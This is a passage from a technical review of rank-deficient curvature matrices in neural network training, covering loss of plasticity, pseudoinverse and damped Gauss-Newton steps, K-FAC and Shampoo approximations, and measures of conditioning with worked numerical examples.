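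In general, the learning coefficient c is half the rank of H plus a contribution from the null directions, which is zero if they are all flat. In the matrix-sensing example, H has rank 57 at the minimum for both k = 3 and k = 4, but c is 28.5 for k = 3 and 32.75 for k = 4, where the 17 quartic directions add 17/4. However, c measures volume and does not determine the speed of training. The losses θ² and ½(ab)² both have c = 1/2 at the origin, but gradient descent can be far slower on ½(ab)².

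### Shrinking rank and loss of plasticity

Networks trained on a long series of tasks often get worse at learning new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. Several groups attribute this to a drop in the rank of the Hessian. When the task changes, the new errors may lie mostly in directions where the network has little curvature left, so gradient descent cannot reduce them in the available training steps.

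Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, first tested older explanations for this loss on 1,280 MNIST images whose labels they reshuffled for every task. Over 30 runs, ReLU and leaky-ReLU networks lost plasticity, while tanh and purely linear networks did not. The rank of the hidden-layer activations, whose decline is a popular explanation, also fell in the tanh networks, and a penalty that kept it high did not prevent the loss in leaky-ReLU networks. On four larger benchmarks (MNIST with permuted pixels, MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random labels, and 500 two-class tasks from ImageNet), the effective rank of the Hessian at the start of a task fell when plasticity did. Using wider and deeper networks only delayed the loss of plasticity.

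Lewandowski and colleagues could not compute the full Hessian in these experiments, so they used the empirical Fisher matrix instead. To justify this, they argue that a null vector of the Hessian is orthogonal to every example's gradient. This is true of G but not of H in general, as the network abx at a = b = 1/√3 shows. Their comparison with exact Hessians of small networks supports the approximation better. The approximation was accurate during the first few tasks and still followed the trend later, though less closely.

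The result also depends on the definition of rank. Lewandowski and colleagues count how many of the largest singular values make up 99% of the total. *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention* (2025) scales the eigenvalues to sum to 1 and takes the exponential of their entropy. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) counts the eigenvalues above a fixed threshold. The following table applies the three definitions to an artificial spectrum before and after a single eigenvalue grows.

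| Definition | 1,000 eigenvalues equal to 1 | The same, with one raised to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the total | 991 | 1 |
| Entropy | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| Number above 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

So the effective rank can fall without any curvature disappearing, because a growing outlier eigenvalue also lowers it. Such an outlier harms learning differently, by forcing a smaller step size. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the agent adds random noise of size σ to its actions. As σ shrinks, some eigenvalues of the Hessian grow like 1/σ², and the paper proves that the effective rank falls to at most the number of action dimensions times the batch size.

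Prakash and colleagues set the threshold in their linearised model by the length of training. They count an eigenvalue if it exceeds about −log γ/(ηK), so that at most a chosen fraction γ of the error along its eigenvector is left after the K steps of a task. For a linearised ReLU network of width 1,000 on permuted MNIST, with γ = 0.001, the number of eigenvalues above the threshold fell along with training accuracy. They also prove that permuting the pixels does not change the tangent kernel in the limit of infinite width. The new tasks are therefore no harder in themselves, and the decline must come from training on the earlier ones.

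In ordinary convolutional networks on the ImageNet tasks, the spectrum had a broad positive bulk at the start of task 50, but by task 300 only a few isolated eigenvalues were clearly separated from zero. Accuracy was higher when more eigenvalues were above 0.03. As a remedy, Prakash and colleagues combined an L2 penalty with a term that encourages the hidden activations to have high rank. They compared it with six other methods on permuted MNIST, the ImageNet tasks, CIFAR-100 with classes added in stages, and a simulated ant on ground of changing friction, using five random seeds (ten for ImageNet). Networks trained with both terms kept their plasticity on all four benchmarks. The L2 penalty alone failed only on the ImageNet tasks, and the rank term alone failed on all four.

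That last result is awkward for the theory, since the rank term is meant to raise the rank of G. Prakash and colleagues' explanation of the L2 penalty is also doubtful. They argue that it shifts every eigenvalue up by a constant and so keeps more of them above the threshold. But the added curvature pulls the weights towards zero and does not depend on the new task, so it can raise the number of eigenvalues above the threshold without making anything easier to learn. The penalty more likely helps by keeping the weights small. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by measuring the Hessian of the loss without the penalty.

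Neither study isolates the rank as a cause, because the remedies and continued training both change the size of the weights, the number of inactive neurons and the spectrum together. Prakash and colleagues describe their causal claim as empirical, and they have no results for language models. Other explanations remain possible. One is that training gets trapped near regions of weight space that gradient descent cannot easily leave, an idea that *SingularClip* (2026) credits to Joudaki and colleagues.

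## Second-order methods when the curvature matrix cannot be inverted

Second-order methods avoid the slow progress of gradient descent along weakly curved directions by dividing the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the curvature in that direction. Newton's method does this by minimising the quadratic approximation of the loss around the current weights:

L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·d + ½dᵀHd

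Newton's method takes the step d that satisfies Hd = −∇L, so d = −H⁻¹∇L if H has an inverse. The Gauss-Newton method replaces H with G. Natural-gradient descent uses the Fisher matrix F, which equals G for squared-error and cross-entropy losses, so it takes the same steps as Gauss-Newton. If the matrix used is singular, the equation for d has either no solution or infinitely many.

### No solution, or too many

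With H, the Newton system may have no solution. In the network abx with target 1, at a = b = 1/√3, H maps (1, 1) to zero while the gradient points along (1, 1). The quadratic approximation is linear in that direction, so it has no minimum. At nearby points the system has a solution, but the step is useless. At (0.6, 0.6), the curvature along (1, 1) is only 0.08, and the Newton step jumps to (5.4, 5.4), which raises the loss from 0.2 to almost 400. At (0.55, 0.55), the curvature is slightly negative, so the step goes uphill and ends near (−3.6, −3.6).

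The Gauss-Newton system Gd = −g always has a solution, because the gradient g lies in the range of G. The solution is not unique when G is singular, since adding any null vector of G gives another. Under squared loss, all solutions change the training outputs equally to first order, so the training data don't determine which one to choose.

### The pseudoinverse

The usual choice is the shortest solution, d = −G⁺∇L, where G⁺ is the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of G and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero. This solution is the shortest because it has no component in the null space of G, and adding one would only make it longer.

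In the two-weight linear model with training input (2, 1) and target 3, the Jacobian is J = (2, 1), and any step (d₁, d₂) from (0, 0) with 2d₁ + d₂ = 3 fits the example exactly. The shortest such step is (1.2, 0.6), and gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to the same point.

The pseudoinverse gives the shortest solution, which depends on the units of the weights. Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, give an example with output x = ξ₁ + ξ₂ and loss x². At (2, 1) the gradient is (6, 6), and with JᵀJ as the curvature matrix, the pseudoinverse turns it into (3, 3). With ξ₁ written as 2θ₁, the same calculation gives (2.4, 1.2) in the new coordinates, or (4.8, 1.2) in the old ones. The two vectors differ by (1.8, −1.8), a null vector of JᵀJ, so both change the output by 6.

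Van Oostrum and colleagues prove more generally that if a smooth map with a smooth inverse relates two parameterisations, the pseudoinverse steps in both have the same first-order effect on the function. That effect is the projection of the gradient with respect to the function onto the function changes that the parameters can produce, and these are the same in both parameterisations. Replacing the pseudoinverse with any matrix A satisfying GAG = G changes only the step's component in the null space of G, so the first-order effect on the function stays the same.

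The guarantee holds only to first order, because in a nonlinear network two finite steps that differ only in their null components generally lead to different functions. It also does not cover steps taken from different weight settings that compute the same function. For example, the network abx computes zero at both (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 0). With input 1 and target 1, the Jacobian at (1, 0) is (0, 1), and the pseudoinverse step leads to (1, 1), a perfect fit. At the origin the Jacobian is zero, so the step is also zero. Van Oostrum and colleagues use Sard's theorem to show that such exceptional points represent only a set of functions of measure zero, wherever the set of functions the network can compute is smooth.

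A more practical problem is that a pseudoinverse needs a cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (Jiang, Voronin and colleagues, 2026) derives that in very wide networks, whose tangent kernel stays fixed, error components with eigenvalues above the cutoff all shrink at the same rate, while those below it do not change.

Inverting an eigenvalue just above the cutoff can make the weights very sensitive to small errors in the targets. Suppose the linear model has two training inputs, (2, 1) and (2, 1.001), with targets 3 and 3.01. The smaller eigenvalue of G is 2 × 10⁻⁷. Inverting it gives the weights (−3.5, 10), which fit both examples exactly. Without the extra 0.01 in the second target, which might be measurement error, the weights would have been (1.5, 0).

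### Damping

Damping, also known as the Levenberg-Marquardt method, adds a constant δ > 0 to every eigenvalue and solves

(G + δI)d = −∇L

Since G has no negative eigenvalues, G + δI always has an inverse. On a quadratic loss, suppose the weights are a distance c from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The gradient has the component λc, so the damped step moves the weights by

−c · λ/(λ + δ)

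The undamped step would be −c, so damping scales it by λ/(λ + δ). This leaves the step nearly unchanged in directions where λ is far above δ and shrinks it to a small fraction where λ is far below δ. Along a null direction the gradient is zero, so the weights don't move. As δ goes to zero, the factor goes to 1 for every nonzero eigenvalue, and the damped step approaches the pseudoinverse step. In the example with two similar inputs, δ = 10⁻³ gives weights of about (1.20, 0.60) instead of (−3.5, 10).

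The next table compares how many steps each method needs to shrink the error a thousandfold when the largest eigenvalue is 1. Gradient descent uses a step size of 1, damping uses δ = 10⁻³, and the pseudoinverse uses a cutoff of 10⁻⁴.

| Eigenvalue | Gradient descent | Damped Gauss-Newton | Pseudoinverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | 6,900 | 10 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 million | 6,900 | never |
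| 0 | never | never | never |

In directions whose eigenvalues are far below the damping δ, damped Gauss-Newton is as badly conditioned as gradient descent, but it converges faster by a factor of the largest eigenvalue divided by δ, which is 1,000 here. Jiang and colleagues note that if δ equals the smallest eigenvalue, the fastest component converges only about twice as fast as the slowest. This choice of δ is impossible when the smallest eigenvalue is zero, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is usually too small to use instead, because each step can amplify gradient noise by up to a factor of 1/δ.

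Damping resembles an L2 penalty, but it changes only the curvature matrix, not the gradient, so it does not move the minima. The damped step depends on the units of the weights, even in its first-order effect on the function, because δI adds the same constant to every diagonal entry regardless of those units.

Damping H is harder, because δ must exceed the absolute value of the most negative eigenvalue. For the 70-billion-parameter model in which Granziol estimated eigenvalues from −82,000 to 21,000, δ would have to be above 82,000. Even along the direction with the largest positive curvature, the damped step would then be only about a fifth of the Newton step.

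Fast progress along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues is not always desirable. Jiang and colleagues trained a two-layer network on MNIST with its initial weights multiplied by 8, which makes the network fit the training images long before it does well on test images. Damped Gauss-Newton shortened this delay but reached a lower final test accuracy than Adam. Switching to a first-order method partway through training restored the accuracy.

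### Solving a system the size of the batch

For p parameters, G + δI is a p × p matrix, and solving with it directly takes on the order of p³ operations. But if p is much larger than the number of examples times the number of outputs, almost all of its eigenvalues equal δ, and a much smaller system gives the same step. Multiplying out both sides confirms that

(JᵀJ + δI)Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + δI)

since both equal JᵀJJᵀ + δJᵀ. Multiplying by the two inverses gives

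(JᵀJ + δI)⁻¹Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ + δI)⁻¹

The matrix on the left is p × p, and the one on the right has one row for each pair of an example and an output. Under squared loss the gradient is Jᵀr/N, where r is the vector of errors, so the damped step is

d = −Jᵀ(JJᵀ + NδI)⁻¹r

For J = (2, 1), the large matrix has diagonal entries 4 + δ and 1 + δ and off-diagonal entries 2. Its determinant is δ(5 + δ). Multiplying its inverse by Jᵀ gives

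(2δ, δ) / (δ(5 + δ)) = (2, 1)/(5 + δ)

The small matrix is the single number 5 + δ, and dividing Jᵀ by it gives the same answer. With r = −3, the step is (6, 3)/(5 + δ), which approaches (1.2, 0.6) as δ approaches 0.

The small system is also less sensitive to rounding. With δ = 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic, 4 + δ and 1 + δ round to 4 and 1, so the 2 × 2 matrix becomes exactly singular. In the small system, 5 + δ rounds to 5, which changes the answer by two parts in a billion.

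Korbit, Adeoye and colleagues, in *Exact Gauss-Newton optimization for training deep neural networks*, built an optimiser on this identity. For a minibatch of b examples with c outputs each, it works as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian J, the errors r and the block-diagonal matrix Q of the second derivatives Mᵢ. Under cross-entropy, r holds the softmax probabilities minus the labels.
2. Solve (QJJᵀ + bδI)x = r, a system with bc unknowns.
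3. Take −Jᵀx as the step direction, and average it with earlier directions.
4. Choose the step length by a line search, which tries different lengths and checks the loss.
5. Compare the actual drop in the loss with the drop that the quadratic approximation predicted. Lower δ if they agree, and raise it if the loss fell much less.

(The published proof uses the inverse of Q, which does not exist for cross-entropy because every Mᵢ has a zero eigenvalue. The result still holds, because (JᵀQJ + bδI)Jᵀ = Jᵀ(QJJᵀ + bδI) requires no inverse of Q.)

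The older Woodbury formula also reduces the problem to a small system, but it requires two slow matrix products where Exact Gauss-Newton requires one. With 32 examples, ten outputs and 2 million parameters, Korbit and colleagues measured 0.052 seconds per solve for Exact Gauss-Newton and 0.075 for the Woodbury formula. The Woodbury formula also divides by the damping δ, so it fails at δ = 0. Exact Gauss-Newton works without damping if QJJᵀ is invertible, which is possible for regression but never for cross-entropy, where Q is singular.

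Korbit and colleagues compared it with five other optimisers on three regression datasets and a set of film reviews, using a network of 4,449 parameters, minibatches of 128 and ten random seeds. It had the lowest final test error on all three regression tasks and tied for the best accuracy on the reviews. The margins were small. On California house prices, its error was 0.518 and Adam's was 0.519, both with a standard deviation of 0.009. In two reinforcement-learning games, no optimiser had a clear advantage.

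Solving the minibatch system exactly does not make its curvature matrix a good approximation of the full-dataset matrix. With 128 examples and one output, the minibatch matrix has rank at most 128, so it has zero curvature in at least 4,321 of the 4,449 directions, though many of these have curvature on the full dataset. The step has no component in any of the minibatch's null directions.

The method also becomes impractical with many outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 has 51 million outputs on a single sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a matrix with one row and one column per output would have 2.6 × 10¹⁵ entries.

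### Approximations that lose the null space

Optimisers for large networks therefore simplify the curvature matrix. Most ignore curvature between layers, which leaves one diagonal block per layer, and then approximate each block.

K-FAC approximates each layer's block of the curvature matrix with a Kronecker product A ⊗ B, which replaces each entry aᵢⱼ of A with the block aᵢⱼB. On each example, the derivative of an output with respect to a layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input z and a backpropagated signal g. The true block averages (zzᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ) over the data, whereas K-FAC averages zzᵀ and ggᵀ separately before taking their Kronecker product. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has 10¹² entries and the two factors have 10⁶ each. If both factors are invertible, the inverse of A ⊗ B is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, so K-FAC only has to invert the two smaller matrices.

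K-FAC's approximation can have a smaller null space than the true block. Suppose there are two examples, with z = g = (1, 0) on one and z = g = (0, 1) on the other. The true block is 4 × 4 and has rank 2. A and B are both half the identity, so K-FAC gives a quarter of the identity, which has rank 4. If both factors use the same data, the approximation cannot have null directions that the true block lacks. If A maps a vector to zero, that vector is orthogonal to z on every example, so the true block has the corresponding null directions too. The same argument applies to B, with g in place of z.

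Ignoring curvature between layers also removes null directions. In the network abx at (1, 1), every entry of G is 1, and the null direction (1, −1) raises one layer's weight while lowering the other's. Keeping only the diagonal gives the identity, which has no null space. A ReLU neuron's rescaling direction is removed in the same way if the neuron has nonzero input and output weights and is active on some examples.

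Losing these directions can make a step overshoot. At (1.1, 0.8), where the output is 0.88, the pseudoinverse step leads to about (1.15, 0.87) and an output of 1.004. The layer-by-layer step corrects the whole error in each layer as if the other layer were fixed, so it leads to about (1.25, 0.91) and an output of 1.14, which is further from the target than before. Halving the layer-by-layer step would fix the problem here, so a line search is useful for such methods.

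*Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes K-FAC and the newer optimisers Shampoo and SOAP as positive-definite approximations of this block-diagonal, Kronecker-factored kind. It also derives Shampoo from the symmetries of the network. Exchanging two hidden units leaves the loss unchanged, so one gradient determines the gradients at all the rearranged weights, and the variation among these gradients gives an estimate of curvature. Allowing sign flips as well gives Shampoo and Muon, which sets all the nonzero singular values of a layer's gradient matrix to 1. Because these symmetries are discrete, they give no information about null directions.

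Granziol and Juarev tested the block-diagonal assumption on the Hessians H of two language models. They multiplied H by a random vector v and took the part of Hv for one transformer layer. They then set v to zero outside that layer and multiplied again. If H were block-diagonal, the two results would agree, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

| Model | Layers | Relative error | Cosine |
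|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters, on WikiText | 28 | 0.941 | 0.311 |
| DeepSeek coder, 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on code | 24 | 1.214 | 0.004 |

The finding for Qwen is convincing. The parts of v in different layers are independent, so the other layers' contributions should be roughly perpendicular to a layer's own. The squared cosine and the squared error should then add up to about 1, and they add up to 0.98. Based on the squared cosine, a layer's own block accounts for about a tenth of the squared length of the result.

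For the coder model, the sum is 1.47, which is hard to explain by curvature between layers. Noise may have dominated the measurement, since two unrelated vectors would give similar numbers and the absolute differences were only about 0.004, below the typical error of such products in 16-bit arithmetic. Granziol and Juarev instead attribute the result to strong coupling between layers.

Both tests use H, which includes the functional Hessian, while most of these optimisers approximate G. A random vector also differs from a gradient, so a poor match does not show that layer-by-layer steps are bad.

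### Full Gauss-Newton for language models

Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, measured how much is lost by using these approximations. They trained language models with 45 million and 150 million parameters using G for the whole network, without forming or inverting it. At each step they replaced the network with its linear approximation and the loss with its quadratic approximation. They then minimised the resulting quadratic function with many steps of Muon on fresh minibatches and chose the step length by a line search.

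Starting from the same briefly trained model, they counted the steps each method needed to reach a loss of 3.25 with batches so large that enlarging them further no longer helped:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| Full Gauss-Newton | 54 |
| Gauss-Newton, layer by layer | 78 |
| SOAP | 292 |

Muon alone needed about 16 times as many steps as full Gauss-Newton. Including curvature between layers saved 24 steps, while replacing the approximation within each layer with the exact block saved more than 200. The layer-by-layer version needed smaller step lengths in its line search to remain stable, as expected if the updates to different layers correct the same error.

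The step counts do not measure training time, because one full Gauss-Newton step used 240 million tokens, equivalent to about 1,800 Muon steps in sequence. Abreu and colleagues report that their implementation is roughly 1.5 times slower than standard training. When they trained the larger model on a fixed 3 billion tokens, SOAP did as well as Gauss-Newton up to batches of about 4 million tokens. At 120 million tokens per batch, however, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, stayed above 4.4.

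The results depended on the inner optimiser and its starting point, so Abreu and colleagues infer that they did not reach the exact Gauss-Newton step. If G is singular, the exact step is not unique, and the inner optimiser determines its component in the null space. Stopping the optimiser early also acts similarly to damping, because directions with small eigenvalues take longest to converge.

Using the exact cross-entropy loss on the linearised network, instead of its quadratic approximation, made little difference, so the error of that approximation did not limit progress per step.

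### Convergence proofs and the smallest eigenvalue

Many proofs that Gauss-Newton methods converge assume that the smallest eigenvalue of G, or of the tangent kernel, is positive. *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (Zheng, Wang and Yang, 2026) proves linear convergence for networks of fixed width. The proof treats the network as a function on its whole input domain, so a shortage of data does not matter. But it assumes that every weight change alters the function to first order, which is equivalent to G being invertible. A tanh network without redundant units can satisfy this assumption, but standard attention cannot, because of the symmetry of its query and key weights.

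Cayci (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, avoids the assumption by using damping and a curvature matrix that accumulates over training. For wide networks with smooth activations that stay near their starting weights, the average training error after k steps exceeds the best nearby value by at most an amount of order

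(1/k)(r̄ log k + δ + 1/δ) + 1/√m

where m is the width and r̄ is the rank of the average of JᵀJ along the path. A null space therefore improves the bound, because r̄ takes the place of the number of parameters. Cayci's bound on generalisation, the gap between training and test error, behaves differently. It assumes a non-degenerate kernel and becomes tighter as the smallest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix grows.

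Damping also determines how fast a method converges close to a surface of minima. With constant δ, each step leaves the fraction δ/(λ + δ) of the error, so convergence is linear. Duan and Lyu (2025), in *Regularized Overestimated Newton*, let the damping shrink with the gradient. For convex losses they use the step

d = −(B + δI)⁻¹∇L, with δ = √(C‖∇L‖)

Here B is a matrix whose curvature is at least that of H in every direction, and C bounds how fast H changes as the weights move.

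If B = H and μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of H near the minima, a step leaves a fraction of about δ/μ of the gradient once δ is small. Since δ = √(Cg), where g is the gradient's length, each step takes that length from g to about g^(3/2)√C/μ. With C = μ = 1, successive steps reduce it from 10⁻² to about 10⁻³, 3 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁰. Duan and Lyu prove this superlinear rate, up to a constant, for minima that need not be isolated, if the loss grows at least quadratically with the distance from them.

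To reduce computation, the method approximates H by a matrix of rank k, built from k of its columns, and adds a multiple ρ of the identity, where ρ is the sum of the eigenvalues that the approximation misses. One step takes on the order of pk² operations. If k is at least the rank of H, the approximation is exact and ρ is zero, so the rank deficiency lets the method converge fast with few operations per step. Otherwise convergence is linear, and the effective condition number is (1.2μ + ε)/μ, where ε is the average error of B. The largest eigenvalue of H affects this number only through ε.

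Trained networks do not meet these conditions. Their loss is not convex even near the minima, and it can grow more slowly than quadratically along a null direction, as in matrix factorisation with too many factors. Many tiny eigenvalues are also a problem for this choice of ρ, because a million missed eigenvalues of 10⁻⁶ add up to ρ = 1, although each is negligible. Duan and Lyu tested the method on optimal transport and large linear systems, and did not consider non-convex losses.

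## Measures of conditioning for rank-deficient matrices

The ordinary condition number is infinite for every rank-deficient matrix. Several finite measures can replace it, and they can differ by a factor of 100,000 on the same matrix. This section's example is a 100 × 100 Gauss-Newton matrix G with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.001 and 96 zeros.

### The smallest nonzero eigenvalue

The pseudo-condition number used by Zhao and colleagues is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest nonzero one, which is 100/0.001 = 100,000 in the example. It leaves out the null space because training effectively doesn't move the parameters in those directions. This is provably true for a single step of gradient descent, but only approximately true for Adam or for many steps as G changes.

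On a quadratic loss with step size 1/100, each step multiplies the error along the eigenvalue 0.001 by 0.99999, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 690,000 steps. In general, the same reduction along the slowest direction takes about 6.9 steps per unit of the pseudo-condition number.

Under squared loss, G has the same nonzero eigenvalues as JJᵀ/N, and the factor 1/N cancels in the ratio. The calculation therefore takes three steps:

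1. Compute the Jacobian J, with one row for each pair of a training example and an output.
2. Multiply it by its transpose to get JJᵀ.
3. Diagonalise JJᵀ and divide its largest eigenvalue by the smallest one that counts as nonzero.

For a network with a million parameters, 1,000 examples and ten outputs, JJᵀ has 10⁸ entries and G has 10¹². Diagonalising JJᵀ takes on the order of 10¹² operations, compared with 10¹⁸ for G, and avoids computing the 990,000 zero eigenvalues that come from the shortage of data.

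Deep linear networks allow a smaller matrix still. Zhao and colleagues write G as U(I ⊗ Σ)Uᵀ, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs and U holds the derivatives of the product matrix P with respect to the weights. Two products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so G shares its nonzero eigenvalues with

(I ⊗ Σ^½) UᵀU (I ⊗ Σ^½)

This matrix has one row for each entry of P. For a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten outputs, it has 7,840 rows, regardless of the number of images in the dataset. If the inputs span all 784 dimensions and the weights are generic, the matrix is invertible. The pseudo-condition number of G then equals the ordinary condition number of this matrix, which can be computed without deciding which eigenvalues are zero.

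With cross-entropy, each example's contribution to G shrinks as the network becomes more confident, a complication that Zhao and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose two examples affect the logits of a two-class network in the same way but through separate weights. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on one example and 0.999999 on the other, the pseudo-condition number is about 9,900. It is this large because of the more confident example's direction, which hardly matters because almost all of the remaining loss comes from the other example.

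### A ratio for a whole region

Curvature changes during training, so a condition number computed at one point does not bound the convergence speed elsewhere. Liu and colleagues therefore define a condition number κ for a region of weight space. It is the largest eigenvalue that the Hessian H reaches anywhere in the region, divided by the constant μ of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition there. If gradient descent stays in the region and its step size is the inverse of that largest eigenvalue, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − 1/κ.

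The two-parameter network abx shows the difference. At every minimum, G has one nonzero eigenvalue, so the pseudo-condition number is 1. But that eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1) and 9.11 at (3, 1/3), so any region that includes both points has a ratio of at least 4.6. A step size that is safe at (3, 1/3) is smaller than the best one at (1, 1). (Liu and colleagues remark that their ratio is never below the condition number of the tangent kernel JJᵀ. That is not true of every region. For the single point (1, 0.5), the ratio is 1/1.25 = 0.8, because the largest eigenvalue of H is smaller than that of G.)

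Zhao and colleagues relate a local condition number to training by multiplying one factor of 1 − ημ for each step, with μ measured at the current weights. Their derivation assumes strong convexity, which a singular matrix rules out, but the same product bounds the loss if μ is the local Polyak-Łojasiewicz constant. In a three-layer linear network that they trained for 5,000 epochs on 1,000 small images, the pseudo-condition number stayed between 6 and 12, so its starting value was a fair guide to the whole run.

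For a linear model, the ratio of Liu and colleagues reduces to the condition number of JJᵀ. In the example with four nonzero eigenvalues, it is 100,000 if the training set gives four equations. With a fifth equation, JJᵀ has a zero eigenvalue and the ratio is infinite, because μ has to hold for every possible set of labels, including those the model cannot fit.

Suppose the Jacobian J has 1,000 rows and p columns of independent standard normal entries. The nonzero eigenvalues of JJᵀ then lie roughly between (√p − √1000)² and (√p + √1000)². The pseudo-condition number is about 34 for both p = 500 and p = 2,000, and gradient descent converges at a similar rate in both cases. The condition number of JJᵀ is also about 34 for p = 2,000, but it is infinite for p = 500, because only the larger model can fit arbitrary labels. At p = 1,000, both measures are typically in the millions.

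### Adding a constant to every eigenvalue

The damped condition number is (λₘₐₓ + δ)/(λₘᵢₙ + δ). In the example, with δ = 0.1 and λₘᵢₙ = 0, it is 100.1/0.1 = 1,001. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues use this form in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (2022) for least squares with an L2 penalty. The penalty adds δ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so the damped number describes gradient descent on the penalised loss exactly. Null directions count here because the penalty pulls the weights towards zero along them at the rate δ.

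The same condition number bounds the work needed to solve a damped Gauss-Newton system. *Gauss-Newton Natural Gradient Descent for Shape Learning* (2026) recommends iterative solvers such as conjugate gradients for larger networks, since they need only products Jᵀ(Jv) and never form G. The paper also suggests preconditioning these solvers, because their speed depends on the condition number. The standard bound for conjugate gradients grows with the square root of the condition number, which gives about 120 iterations to reduce the error a thousandfold in the example. In exact arithmetic, the method needs at most one iteration for each distinct eigenvalue whose eigenspace contributes to the gradient, so it finishes in four. A few isolated outliers therefore slow conjugate gradients much less than the standard bound implies.

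The number of Gauss-Newton steps that training takes depends on the factors λ/(λ + δ), and the damped condition number does not predict it. The factors are 0.999, 0.990, 0.909 and 0.0099 for the four nonzero eigenvalues, so the largest is about 101 times the smallest. Reducing the error a thousandfold in the direction with the smallest factor takes about 690 steps.

Raising δ to 1 lowers the damped condition number from 1,001 to 101 and raises the other ratio from 101 to 991. Their product stays close to the pseudo-condition number of 100,000 as long as δ is far above the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. Increasing the damping therefore shifts difficulty from the linear solver to the training steps.

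### The average eigenvalue

Full-batch gradient descent must keep its step size below 2/λₘₐₓ. With one random example per step, the sum of the eigenvalues, or trace, sets the limit instead. Paquette and colleagues analyse SGD on large least-squares problems and find that its speed depends on what they call the averaged condition number. Without a penalty, and in terms of G, this is

trace(G) / (nλ)

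where n is the number of examples and λ the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. It measures time in epochs, or passes through the data. Measured in single steps, the time is proportional to trace(G)/λ, compared with λₘₐₓ/λ for full-batch gradient descent. The ratio of the two is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is 111.001/100 = 1.11 in the example. One step on a single example then makes almost as much progress as one step on the whole dataset. If all 100 eigenvalues were equal, the ratio would be 100, and SGD would need about 100 times as many steps.

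With momentum, full-batch training time grows only with the square root of the condition number. Paquette and colleagues divide the averaged condition number by this square root and call the result the implicit-conditioning ratio. Values below 1 favour SGD. In the example, the ratio is 1,110/316 = 3.5 with 100 training examples and 0.35 with 1,000. These values are only illustrations, because the theory requires the largest eigenvalue to be far below the trace. The ratio tended to favour SGD on MNIST and two versions of CIFAR, whereas tightly packed spectra favoured momentum.

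*SGD in the Large* (2021) found that average-case rates for SGD on strongly convex problems do not depend on the largest eigenvalue. *Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes* (Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to models such as logistic regression, where the average eigenvalue again replaces the largest. None of these results covers a deep network whose curvature changes during training.

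### Ratios from gradient noise

Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, measure the conditioning of a different matrix, the covariance of per-example gradients. They divide its smallest nonzero eigenvalue by its largest, so higher values mean better conditioning. They conjecture that a larger learning rate or a smaller batch improves this ratio for both the covariance and H. Early in training, the largest eigenvalue of H grows until steps along its eigenvector become unstable. A larger learning rate stops this growth sooner, with less effect on the other eigenvalues.

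Their experiments support this for the covariance. In a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the ratio peaked at 0.37 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 0.24 with 0.01. The pattern also held for a residual network, a recurrent network, the language model BERT and a network trained on ImageNet. They did not test the conjecture about the ratio for H, but the largest eigenvalue of H behaved as predicted, peaking at 26 with the larger learning rate and 211 with the smaller.

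Ratios of 0.37 and 0.24 correspond to condition numbers of 2.7 and 4.2. These are so low because of how Jastrzębski and colleagues estimated the smallest eigenvalue. They took 25 minibatch gradients, subtracted their mean and computed the 25 × 25 matrix of inner products, which has 24 nonzero eigenvalues. The full covariance can have thousands of nonzero eigenvalues, and the smallest of them need not be close to the 24th eigenvalue of the small matrix. If the noise spreads over far more than 25 directions, the minibatch gradients are nearly perpendicular outside the few leading directions, and the 24th eigenvalue reflects the total noise there. The ratio then describes how strongly a few directions dominate the noise, which is closer to the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue than to the pseudo-condition number. When they checked the method, they compared only the largest eigenvalue with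 its single-example counterpart.

### Effective dimension

The effective dimension, which comes from David MacKay's work on Bayesian model fitting in the early 1990s, is the sum of λ/(λ + δ) over all eigenvalues λ. Each term is close to 1 when the data determine a direction much more strongly than the penalty does, and close to 0 when the penalty is much stronger. With δ = 0.1, the example gives 0.999 + 0.990 + 0.909 + 0.010, or about 2.9, and the 96 null directions add nothing.

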